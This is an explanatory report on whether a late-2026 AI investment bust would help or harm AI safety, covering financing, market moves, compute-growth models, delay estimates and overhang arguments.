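# Whether an AI investment bust would help or harm AI safety

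## What would count as an AI investment bust, and has one begun?

An AI investment bust is a sharp, lasting fall in the money that investors and lenders put into artificial intelligence companies, chips and data centres. AI safety is the technical and political work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over them. Frontier developers, the few companies and institutes that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, rely largely on outside money to cover their enormous costs. If that money became scarce, they would probably move more slowly. Some people who worry about AI would welcome the delay, while others expect safety work to lose funding first.

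A bust that slowed AI progress would push back timelines, the forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, such as automating most skilled work. It might also weaken race pressure, a company's incentive to skimp on safety because a rival may get ahead. But a slump could also leave an overhang of idle chips and untried ideas, which would let progress jump when investment returns. A crash could also change who owns AI chips, which could make compute governance easier or harder. Compute governance means controlling or monitoring AI chips and data centres to enforce rules on AI. Open-weight models largely escape such control because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter them.

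All this was fairly hypothetical until October 2026, when AI shares began a steep fall.

### What "help" and "harm" mean

A bust helps AI safety if it makes serious harm from AI less likely than in an otherwise identical world where investment continues, and harms AI safety if it makes serious harm more likely.

Suppose customers stop paying for AI because the models turn out to be much weaker than everyone thought. A sensible person would then worry less about AI, but not because of the bust, since the comparison world without a bust has the same weak models and more money. Lost pensions and jobs are real harms, but they count here only if they change the chance of serious harm from AI. Delay alone doesn't count either, at least over the long run. If a catastrophe comes three years later and is just as likely, the bust has helped only by giving people three more years, unless somebody used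 those years to make the catastrophe less likely.

### Who pays for frontier AI, and what the money buys

The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. They build data centres for their own models and rent capacity to others. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model that estimates AI-related capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips and data centres) at about $765 billion in 2026 and about $1.6 trillion a year by 2031.

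Hyperscalers used to pay for AI investment out of profits. Croucher reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026) that, according to the European Central Bank's November 2026 Financial Stability Review, free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure) turned negative in 2026 at most American hyperscalers. They increasingly fill the gap with debt, some of it off their balance sheets.

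Private investors have provided most of the funding for frontier developers that are not part of a hyperscaler. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reached a valuation of $1.25 trillion in its latest private financing. Anthropic later became the first big company whose main business is frontier models to sell shares to the public.

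Neoclouds are newer companies that buy AI chips, often with borrowed money, and rent them out. CoreWeave is the best known. Some of the funding in the industry is circular. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* explains that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, owns shares in AI companies and lends to them, and they buy its chips. Nvidia is also a major investor in CoreWeave.

Most of this money buys compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Much of the spending is already promised. In its prospectus, the filing required before a company sells shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed commitments of over $70 billion for the next twelve months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045. OpenAI has committed to spending around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Neither company could pay these bills from its current revenue, so both depend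 on growth, new investors, or suppliers willing to renegotiate.

### Three kinds of bust

The mildest kind of bust is a fall in share prices while companies keep to their spending plans. The word "bust" is a stretch here, since the data centres still get built, but lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money. A firm whose shares have halved must sell twice as many new ones to raise the same sum, and its lenders have less equity protecting them against losses.

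In a funding squeeze, investors and lenders stop financing AI, so spending falls even though the models still work and customers still want them. A company's fate depends on how much it relies on outside funding, so a hyperscaler with a large advertising business can carry on where a neocloud can't. Croucher cites the telecoms boom of the late 1990s as a precedent. Capital spending soared, and a wave of bankruptcies followed. Demand for the networks eventually caught up, but many of the companies that built them did not survive.

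In a demand failure, customers will not pay enough for AI to justify its cost, so both spending and belief in the technology fall.

The cause of a bust matters because two busts that cut spending by the same amount could have very different effects. After a funding squeeze, the people who run AI companies still think enormous rewards are within reach, and they will pursue them again as soon as they can borrow the money. After a demand failure, many of them would no longer think so, and neither would many of the legislators and donors who had taken AI seriously because of what it seemed about to do.

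Each of these differs from an AI winter, a period when progress disappoints, funders withdraw and research stalls, as happened in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s. Research can continue through a bust. The internet's builders lost fortunes around 2000, but search, online shopping and cloud computing still grew afterwards. A demand failure that lasted for years could turn into a winter, but only if research progress stalled as well as funding.

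In a deliberate pause, unlike in a bust, developers or governments choose which work to stop or slow. They might halt the largest training runs and leave safety research alone. The two can still interact. In September 2026, AI and chip shares promptly fell around the world after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and other industry leaders agreed, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). Chip shares recovered within about a week.

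### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq composite, a technology-heavy share index, peaked on 6 October 2026. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September for the first time in over three years, and trouble appeared early in the debt market. AI-related companies sold $13 billion of high-yield bonds (debt from borrowers with weaker credit ratings) in September. That market then "essentially shut", according to Hindustan Times' *The Month That Rocked the AI Trade and Rewired Wall Street*. On 8 October traders focused on a Financial Times report that OpenAI had projected annualized revenue $20 billion below what some investors had expected. By 15 October a CoreWeave bond due in 2031 yielded over 10 percentage points more than comparable US government debt, the level at which traders start to call a bond distressed.

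Share prices fell sharply on 5 November, two days after midterm elections in which Democrats who promised tougher rules on AI and data centres won both houses of Congress. The S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). The Nasdaq lost 5.5%, its worst day in roughly 19 months according to Cabot Wealth's *AI Stocks Have Crashed, Now What?* (2026), and the sell-off erased about $2.5 trillion of market value. Shares recovered much of the loss within days. CoreWeave's rose 24.7% in one day (Choe, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*, 2026).

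Then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a woman whom many suspected of spying for China. The company's shares lost $573 billion in a week, the largest weekly loss on record for any company. On 20 November the Nasdaq fell by more than 5% for the second time in just over a fortnight. Hindustan Times' *How much more air can come out of the AI trade?* noted that the index had fallen that much on only nine days in a decade. It was now a fifth below its October peak and down 10% on the week, its worst week since March 2020. Nvidia had lost nearly half its value in little more than a month.

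Anthropic had chosen to list that week, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The offering price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion with stock options and restricted shares, or about $1.1 trillion without them. Reports of the sum it raised range from $81 billion to nearly $120 billion, depending mostly on which share sales are included. The basic sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, the figure in HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more shares, which took the offering to $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately, at the same price, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic,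 2026). The total was about $119.5 billion before fees. More than a fifth of it came from companies that make AI chips or rent them out, so part of the money may well return to those companies.

The shares rose 17% on their first day and fell more than 8% on their second. On 25 November they touched $73.85, 11% below the offering price. That day was the low point for much of the sector, and CNA (2026) set out the damage:

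- The Nasdaq-100, which tracks the largest companies on the exchange, was briefly 20% below its October record, the usual threshold for a bear market.
- The main index of chip companies had lost more than 43% since its own record in June.
- CoreWeave's 2031 bonds yielded almost 18%.
- Spreads on five-year credit-default swaps reached records for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave. A credit-default swap is insurance against a borrower failing to pay, and the spread is its yearly price.

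The 18% yield is more worrying than Alphabet's record spread. Alphabet is so profitable that its spreads are normally very low, so even a record one may be small. A neocloud that had to take on new debt at close to 18% would need to cover the interest with income from chips that lose value every year, and few rental contracts seem likely to pay enough for that.

The rebound was nearly as abrupt. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and by 27 November Wall Street had finished its strongest week in more than a year (Troise, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, 2026). On 1 December Anthropic's shares stood at $110.76, though Nvidia's were still about 34% below their October record (The Business Times, *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies*, 2026). The Nasdaq closed on 3 December at 24,773, up 6.6% for the year (La Nación, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday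 12/3/2026*, 2026). The next day, a report about OpenAI's sales triggered another fall in AI shares. With an hour of trading left, Nvidia was down 8.1%, CoreWeave 12% and the Nasdaq 2.4% (Associated Press, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026).

### Which kind of bust does this look like?

AI share prices have certainly fallen, but recent company results have been strong. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on 17 November, more than double that of a year earlier, and its sales forecast beat analysts' expectations. Dell and HPE, which make AI servers, raised their outlooks in the same week that their shares tumbled. The European Central Bank was worried about debt but accepted that the hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations.

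Revenue is a lagging sign, though. Nvidia's sales in one quarter reflect decisions its customers made well before it, so they would be among the last things to drop if hyperscalers lost confidence. Share prices reflect expectations about future earnings, and they are less reassuring. A year ago investors paid more than 30 times the next twelve months' expected earnings for the companies in the Nasdaq; by 20 November they paid less than 20 times. For chipmakers the ratio fell from nearly 35 to ten. Since the index was still up for the year in early December, much of that drop must come from analysts raising their earnings forecasts without share prices rising to match.

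Wang and Chen offer a way to think about this. They split the price of an asset into a fundamental part, the discounted value of the cash it will produce, and a bubble part that rests on the hope of selling to somebody else for more:

$$P_t = F_t + B_t$$

In the simplest case, the bubble part has to grow at investors' required rate of return for as long as it survives. Nobody observes $F_t$, so an analyst must estimate it, and a price that looks too high may only mean that the estimate left something out. Assessing the market as of May 2026, Wang and Chen concluded that AI was a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They saw the danger in highly valued private model developers, speculative data-centre projects and application companies with thin profits, but thought the largest listed infrastructure companies had substantial support from actual revenue.

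The bond market in the autumn supports them, since lenders turned first against companies like CoreWeave. The stock market fits less well, since chipmakers with soaring revenue fell the most. One explanation is that the two layers are not really separate. A chipmaker's earnings come from its customers' spending, so if the customers are overspending, the bubble is already included in the chipmaker's $F_t$. The investor Stan Druckenmiller made a similar point in October when he said that Nvidia was "overearning" and that this would end.

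There is also evidence of a funding squeeze, but only for the weaker borrowers. They faced a high-yield market that had almost closed and, in CoreWeave's case, extremely high yields. OpenAI cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered its target valuation. Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about supporting its customers' data-centre loans. Yet Anthropic raised its $119.5 billion in the same month, and Amazon announced on 1 December that it was seeking $13 billion through convertible notes, which are debt that holders can exchange for shares. Investors and lenders have become more selective and are charging more, but they are still financing AI. The fall in AI shares also hasn't lasted long enough to meet the definition of a bust. AI shares fell and recovered several times in 2026, and money managers disagree about whether this fall is different.

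The case for a demand failure was mostly theoretical until December. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo had pointed out that analysts expected the operating cash flow of technology companies selling AI to double between 2025 and 2028, to around $2.4 trillion, while analysts covering the companies that buy it expected much smaller gains in cash. The two forecasts can hardly both be right. Morgan Stanley's figures are more hopeful, with profit margins at companies it classes as AI adopters expected to widen by 4.6 percentage points this year. Companies may also pay for AI just to keep up with competitors, as they do for advertising, in which case the sellers could prosper without their customers earning any more.

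The Wall Street Journal report that upset the market on 4 December is the first direct sign of weak demand at a leading developer. The report, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own outlook. The figures come from unnamed people, and Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* could not verify them, though Reuters had reported $50 billion for September. The Journal's sources blamed a lacklustre new model, GPT-6.2. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone, to $81 billion. So far this looks more like customers preferring one supplier to another than giving up on AI.

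OpenAI's difficulties could still spread to its suppliers. Oracle and Nvidia rely on it as a major customer, and its $750 billion of computing commitments depend on growth that it did not have in October or November. If investors refused to keep funding OpenAI, its suppliers would face lower demand for chips and data centres, and their lenders would have reason to reconsider lending to them.

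## How much would a bust slow the development of frontier AI?

If lenders did turn away from OpenAI's suppliers, model development would slow because less compute would be available. A developer uses its chips to serve customers, do safety research and advance the frontier (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026). Advancing the frontier means training new models and running experiments to find out which ideas to build into the next model. Experiments probably take far more compute than training. In one calculation, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that training accounts for a tenth of the compute a developer uses for research.

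Those experiments produce what researchers call algorithmic progress, meaning ways to get the same performance from less compute. A cut in spending therefore shrinks both the next training run and the experiments that would have made that run more efficient.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that a frontier training run cost about $500 million in compute by early 2026, and that the next generation could cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If this spending fails to earn revenue, companies may cut it sharply, and further progress would depend more on better algorithms.

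### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and that better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. The product of the two, effective compute, grows 7.5-fold a year. Now hold spending flat. Chips keep getting better for the price, so compute might still grow 1.3-fold, and with fewer experiments algorithmic progress might fall to 1.7-fold. Effective compute then grows about 2.2-fold. Because growth compounds, the time it takes to repeat one boom year's progress is a ratio of logarithms:

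$$\frac{\ln(2.5 \times 3)}{\ln(1.3 \times 1.7)} \approx 2.5 \text{ years}$$

In other words, a year of flat spending yields about five months of boom progress and loses the other seven.

Published estimates exist for the boom half of this calculation. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The leading developers have been growing faster than the market as a whole, with Anthropic's compute spending rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. For algorithms, Whitfill and colleagues estimate growth of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about twofold to 37-fold, so the 3 in the example could be badly wrong. The flat-spending figures of 1.3 and 1.7 are guesses.

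### A model of slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues have also published the closest thing to a forecast of what a slowdown would do. They measure capability by a yardstick from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, that the system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Their model has two equations:

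$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute, $A$ is the multiplier that algorithms apply to it, and $E$ is compute for experiments. In the second equation, $\lambda$ sets how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Time horizons and research compute both grew at steady exponential rates up to 2025. In the model, this implies that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one would halve the other.

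The result depends on $F$ being a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each made up of models that differ in size but share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, flattening somewhat at the top. They don't treat the test as decisive. If the flattening is real, slow compute growth causes a longer delay. In the version of the model that includes it, systems that can do week-long tasks arrive seven years later, compared with two years later in the main version.

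The main forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projection of its computing costs, in which growth stays near its historical pace until about 2028 and then slows. In that forecast, systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The same milestone at 80% reliability arrives seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. By the same logic, a milestone that developers reach before funding runs short isn't delayed at all. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two years should therefore expect much less delay from a bust than someone who expects them in ten.

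OpenAI's projection did not describe a bust, since the company still expected to spend more each year. A funding squeeze could start earlier and reduce spending more. On the other hand, the forecast measures delay against a world in which compute keeps growing at its old pace, which was never likely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued in 2025 that growth would slow because bigger projects take longer to finish, and because investors who are unsure of their returns would rather build a little, see what it earns, and then decide whether to build more. Some of the slowdown would therefore happen even without a bust.

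The basic model leaves out research staff. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes them, with labour accounting for about two-thirds of the research input, based on an earlier estimate for OpenAI. In that version, if OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts progress by about 45% instead of 50%. They did not calculate the effect of flat spending, so the last two rows of the table apply their formula to that case, keeping the guess that flat spending lets compute grow 1.3-fold a year.

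| Growth per year in the boom | Growth per year with flat spending | Time to repeat one boom year's progress | Progress lost per flat year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 2.5×, algorithms 3× | Compute 1.3×, algorithms 1.7× | 2.5 years | 7 months |
| Compute 2.5×, algorithms 3.5× | Compute 1.3×, algorithms 1.7× | 2.7 years | 8 months |
| Compute 5×, algorithms 3.5× | Compute 1.3×, algorithms 1.7× | 3.6 years | 9 months |
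| Compute 2.5×, staff 1.6× | Compute 1.3×, staff 1.6× | 2.3 years | 7 months |
| Compute 2.5×, staff 1.6× | Compute 1.3×, staff unchanged | 4.4 years | 9 months |

The last column hardly varies, even though the third varies a lot. Whatever the inputs, each year of flat spending seems to delay progress by seven to nine months. It is harder to predict whether a bust would flatten spending, and for how long.

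### The case for a large delay, and for a small one

A commenter on the newsletter of Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, thought a burst bubble might slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. They argued that AI progress comes from exponential growth in compute and algorithms. That growth depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field, and a bust would break both trends. The commenter contrasted this with the iPhone, which a shortage of money would hardly have held back, since by 2017 Apple had over $250 billion in cash and no good way to invest it.

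Todd agreed, provided that investment in compute "declines significantly and stays down". He doubted that a crash would necessarily cause this, because hyperscalers have steady revenues from other businesses, so share prices can collapse without investment falling much. Past spending has also "baked in" a lot of compute growth, so a cut made today might not be felt for a couple of years, by which time new advances might have brought investors back. This persuaded the commenter, who now thinks falling investment and weaker capabilities are less likely to reinforce each other. But Todd admitted that his point about hyperscalers was stronger when he first made it, because debt now seems to pay for much more of the compute.

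Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is more confident in *Bubble Politics* that the delay would be small. He expects the big developers to lose some staff and to have their access to compute "pinched", but he says many of their researchers are "missionaries not mercenaries" and funding for the next few years of construction is "mostly committed". He also says that all the compute needed for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, is arguably in the pipeline already. Nobody knows how much compute that would take, so this last claim is weak evidence, while the claim about committed funding is easier to check.

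Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres. Investors led by Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy racks of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due to be released by summer 2027. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Developers raised a further $15.2 billion for data centres at five sites before construction started. Leicht looks right about chips like these. A bust in early 2027 would probably come too late to stop them, and even the collapse of Anthropic wouldn't switch them off for long.

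The same deal covers little more than one gigawatt of computing, though Broadcom and the lenders describe it as the first transaction on a platform meant to support more than 20 by 2028. Epoch AI concluded in August, before the high-yield market closed, that financing was unlikely to limit compute in the near term. Lenders asked 8.5% for the portion of Anthropic's debt that Broadcom did not guarantee, and by late November CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than twice that. CoreWeave is a different and weaker borrower, but anyone raising money for the remaining gigawatts will have to deal with lenders who have just seen its bonds reach that yield.

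Existing chips also limit the slowdown. Once a company has paid for a chip, running it costs little more than the electricity and upkeep, so the owner will usually keep it running even if it never earns back its price. When the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, about 60% of it is less than a year old. If buyers spent the same sum again the next year, at prices that gave them 1.3 times as much compute, the stock would grow by about 80% that year and nearly 60% the year after, still well above the 30% in the worked example. The first year of flat spending would then delay progress by about five months instead of seven.

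Revenue would also cushion a bust, though less. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic paid just under $10 billion for computing between July and September 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Its annualized revenue is $81 billion, so it could probably pay for its existing compute without new investment. But it has promised to spend $70 billion or more in the next twelve months, which would leave little for salaries and other expenses unless revenue keeps growing. OpenAI is less protected because its revenue is smaller and has stopped growing.

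Hyperscalers can fund most of their capital expenditure themselves, though less of it than a year ago. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Microsoft still had cash to spare. If each of the four had spent no more than its own cash flow, their combined capital expenditure for the quarter would have been about $162 billion instead of $207 billion, which is still over 40% more than in the same quarter of 2025. So their spending could keep growing at perhaps half the pace even if they had no outside funding. This estimate is a little generous, because some of their cash comes from AI companies that rent compute with investors' money.

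Frontier developers could also take a larger share of existing compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If a slump made other users give up their chips, the developers might double their share. But their compute spending has been growing three- or fourfold a year, so a doubling would equal only six to eight months of growth, and they could hardly do it twice.

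### Orders and construction in late 2026

The pullback in share prices had not reduced the hyperscalers' budgets when they reported in late October. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the four companies' third-quarter spending at more than $210 billion, up 84% in a year. They planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 as a whole. Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion, which it blamed on late deliveries of capacity from other companies, and Meta had raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. Alphabet expects to spend over $300 billion in 2027, up from just over $200 billion this year, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*.

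Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that about 75% of the company's capital expenditure now goes on short-lived equipment such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier. A company can stop ordering chips much faster than it can abandon a half-built data centre, so budgets like that may be easier to cut than their size suggests.

By the end of October, Nvidia had committed to buying $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. About $203 billion of that falls in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by 75% that year, a forecast it raised in mid-November.

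These are Nvidia's promises to its suppliers, and they don't oblige anybody to buy the finished chips. Nvidia could be wrong about demand, and it has a strong interest in sounding confident. But the commitments make it likely that factories will produce the chips. If customers then lost interest, Nvidia would probably have to cut its prices, and each dollar would buy more compute than it does today. A bust would therefore cut spending on AI by more than it cut compute.

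Builders' order books are also full. The Saudi newspaper Okaz, citing the Financial Times, reported that manufacturers, utilities and mining companies have lost about $4.2 trillion of market value since June as investors reconsidered the data-centre boom. Yet Caterpillar, which makes generators and diggers, has a record backlog of $78 billion. An analyst quoted in the article said construction had not slowed and existing orders already secured much of the industry's expected revenue growth to 2027. Backlogs reflect decisions customers made months or years ago, so they support Todd's claim of a lag but provide little evidence about 2028.

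A bust would most threaten the plans that still need the most new money. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to raise its investment from $88.1 billion this year to $278 billion in 2027. Nvidia is providing $105 billion of credit support for a single campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. If OpenAI could no longer pay, Nvidia could lose a great deal of money and would have good reason to refuse similar requests.

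### Would AI researchers make money matter less?

AI models can do part of the work of AI research, especially the programming, and each improvement speeds up research on the next model. A bust that stopped hiring would matter less if models could do the work of the missing staff. But both the models and the experiments they propose need chips. In a bust, this research would also compete for chips with paying customers, and a company short of cash might well give the customers priority.

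A version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues gives a rough idea of how far this could go. Freeze the supply of chips, and suppose that each gain in algorithmic efficiency lets those chips run proportionally more AI researchers. Research then keeps accelerating without new hardware only if

$$\alpha \times \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of labour in the research input and $\lambda/\beta$ measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds when that input grows. The values they use for OpenAI are 0.67 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.64. On those numbers progress on a fixed stock of chips would continue for a while but gradually fade, so AI researchers would cushion a bust without freeing developers from the need for more compute.

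The estimate is not very far below that threshold, and it comes from a single company. Better algorithms could also make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run, which would raise the product. If the product rose above one, software would keep improving itself ever faster on the same hardware, which is known as a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen, and say their forecasts hold only until it does. If it did happen, a lack of new money would slow progress much less than in any row of the table.

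Direct evidence is scarce. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. As Globaia explains, the assessment is a subjective estimate for one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close developers are to the threshold. If AI's share of the research keeps growing, though, a bust in 2027 would probably slow progress more than one in 2030.

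### The delay from each kind of bust

A price fall would barely slow AI development. Some neoclouds would drop projects, and the delay might range from nothing to a few months. For the hyperscalers, the autumn of 2026 has so far fit this scenario.

A funding squeeze would take longer to slow development, because chips that companies have already ordered would keep arriving through 2027. If spending on compute then stayed flat for two years, the arithmetic above implies a delay of about a year, allowing for the chips already in place, though it could easily be half or twice that. The frontier might also be delayed less than the average developer. Alphabet trains its own frontier models, and based on the cash-flow figures it would need to cut its spending far less than OpenAI or SpaceX would, so it might continue at close to its previous pace while its rivals fell behind.

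A demand failure could cause the longest delay, because revenue would dry up along with investment and hyperscalers would have no reason to keep buying chips with their own cash. Compute would not shrink at first. Even if purchases halved, the world's stock of compute would still grow by about 40% in a year. But spending could stay low for a long time. Five years of flat spending would delay progress by roughly three years, and deep cuts would delay it longer. Weak models would cause some of that delay even without a bust, and it would be very hard to tell how much.

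## Would the extra time be useful, and would it last?

A funding squeeze that delayed frontier AI by a year or so would help AI safety only if researchers and governments achieved something in that time. Much of the gain could disappear if developers caught up once investors returned.

### Why more time might help

Hiring more people doesn't speed up research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. *A note about differential technological development*, a forum post about which research to speed up, offers a simplified model in which it takes 1,000 person-years to align an artificial general intelligence, meaning to make it pursue the goals its developers intend. Many people working at once can do 900 of these, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, and the work within each has to be done in sequence. Nobody has measured these quantities. If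 they were roughly right, a richer field wouldn't finish the long pieces any sooner, so extra years would be worth more than extra money, though one or two extra years would cover only a small part of a 25-year piece.

AI agents may weaken this argument. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the effort itself or the tools for dividing the work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project, are one such tool. If agents could do a lot of safety research this way, compute would replace some of the time the research needs, and a bust would give researchers more time but less compute.

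Governments are slow as well. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it became law more than three years later. A public body that evaluates models has to hire people who could earn more at AI companies, negotiate access to the models and find out which tests predict harm. A delay gives it more time to do this, as long as the government doesn't lose interest.

People also learn from the AI they already have, but this helps only if the lessons carry over to stronger systems. A commenter on the same forum post thought the key period starts when people understand the basic design of the systems that will lead to general intelligence and ends when strong superintelligence arrives. They guessed that each doubling of that period could be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the whole future. On this view, a delay now is worth much more if today's language models already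 have that basic design than if a quite different one reaches general intelligence first.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines several of these considerations in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The net benefit of pausing for a month is

$$v = mA - w$$

where $A$ is the total danger that still lies ahead, $m$ is the proportion by which a month of safety research reduces it, and $w$ is the danger of living with the current models for another month. If safety research achieves nothing, $m$ is zero and a pause only prolongs the exposure.

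Gan's illustrative scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. At the start, a month's pause removes about 8% of the remaining danger. By month 16, a pause of the same length does more harm than good, because the models in use are already dangerous and there is little left for new knowledge to protect. The 75% is a judgement by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and nobody knows $m$. The formula shows why people who agree about the danger can disagree about the value of delay.

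### What a bust would leave to work with

Extra time is of limited use to safety researchers who lack strong models or the compute to study them. A bust wouldn't destroy existing models. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a post about what a crash in language models (LLMs) would mean for safety research, counts this as a benefit because researchers could still use the models for alignment. The main benefit it lists is extra time. It argues that if LLMs were a quick path to general intelligence, there would be no bubble, so a burst bubble would mean that general intelligence is further off.

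That inference is shaky. The same post accepts that AI could transform the economy while the companies that make it fail to earn enough, because open-weight models a few months behind would limit what they could charge. A crash with that cause would be weak evidence of how far off general intelligence is. And if the models really were too weak to lead to general intelligence, the bust wouldn't be the cause of the extra time.

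A commenter on the post doubted that a bust would stop the largest training runs. They expected the compute available to the leading models of 2031 to grow 200-fold or more without a bust, and thought a bust might cut it by up to a factor of three. A survivor like Google could hire researchers and take over nearly finished data-centre sites from companies that failed. The commenter estimated that one company with revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion a year could pay for frontier training in 2030. OpenAI was then projecting about $20 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue has since reached $81 billion, so if the estimate is right, one developer could already pay for frontier training from its revenue. That would help research that needs strong models, but it would also make a long delay less likely.

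Compute might even become cheaper for outside researchers, because owners of idle chips would rather rent them at low prices than leave them unused. Researchers would still need grants to pay for it, and many donors would have lost wealth in the same crash. They could keep using open-weight models, but most of the strongest models are not open-weight, and a company short of cash has little reason to give outsiders free access.

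### How the lost progress could return

One argument that a delay would not last is that failing companies would sell their chips or rent them out cheaply, and manufacturers with unsold stock would cut prices. Meanwhile, researchers would keep finding better algorithms. When investors eventually came back, developers could put the cheap chips, the untried ideas and the new money into a single training run, and capability would jump instead of growing steadily.

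The claim about algorithms has some support. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Limits 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025 might do so. But those limits apply to a developer's hardware or computation, whereas a bust would shrink its whole research budget and staff.

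The growth in training runs after a pause can look alarming. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post written in 2023 but published later, doubts the whole argument, and one of its critics replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. Three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, would let a dollar buy 64 times as much compute. Algorithms would contribute at least another factor of 64, and developers' willingness to spend would double each year. Together, these would make the next training run about 32,000 times larger.

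The hardware figure is surely too high. If a dollar bought 1.3 times as much compute each year, as in the worked example of flat spending, compute per dollar would grow 2.2-fold in three years. The critic also said that spending on the largest runs had historically tripled each year, so without the pause the critic's method gives growth of about 110,000-fold over the same period. The pause would still leave developers behind where they would otherwise have been, but most of the growth would arrive at once.

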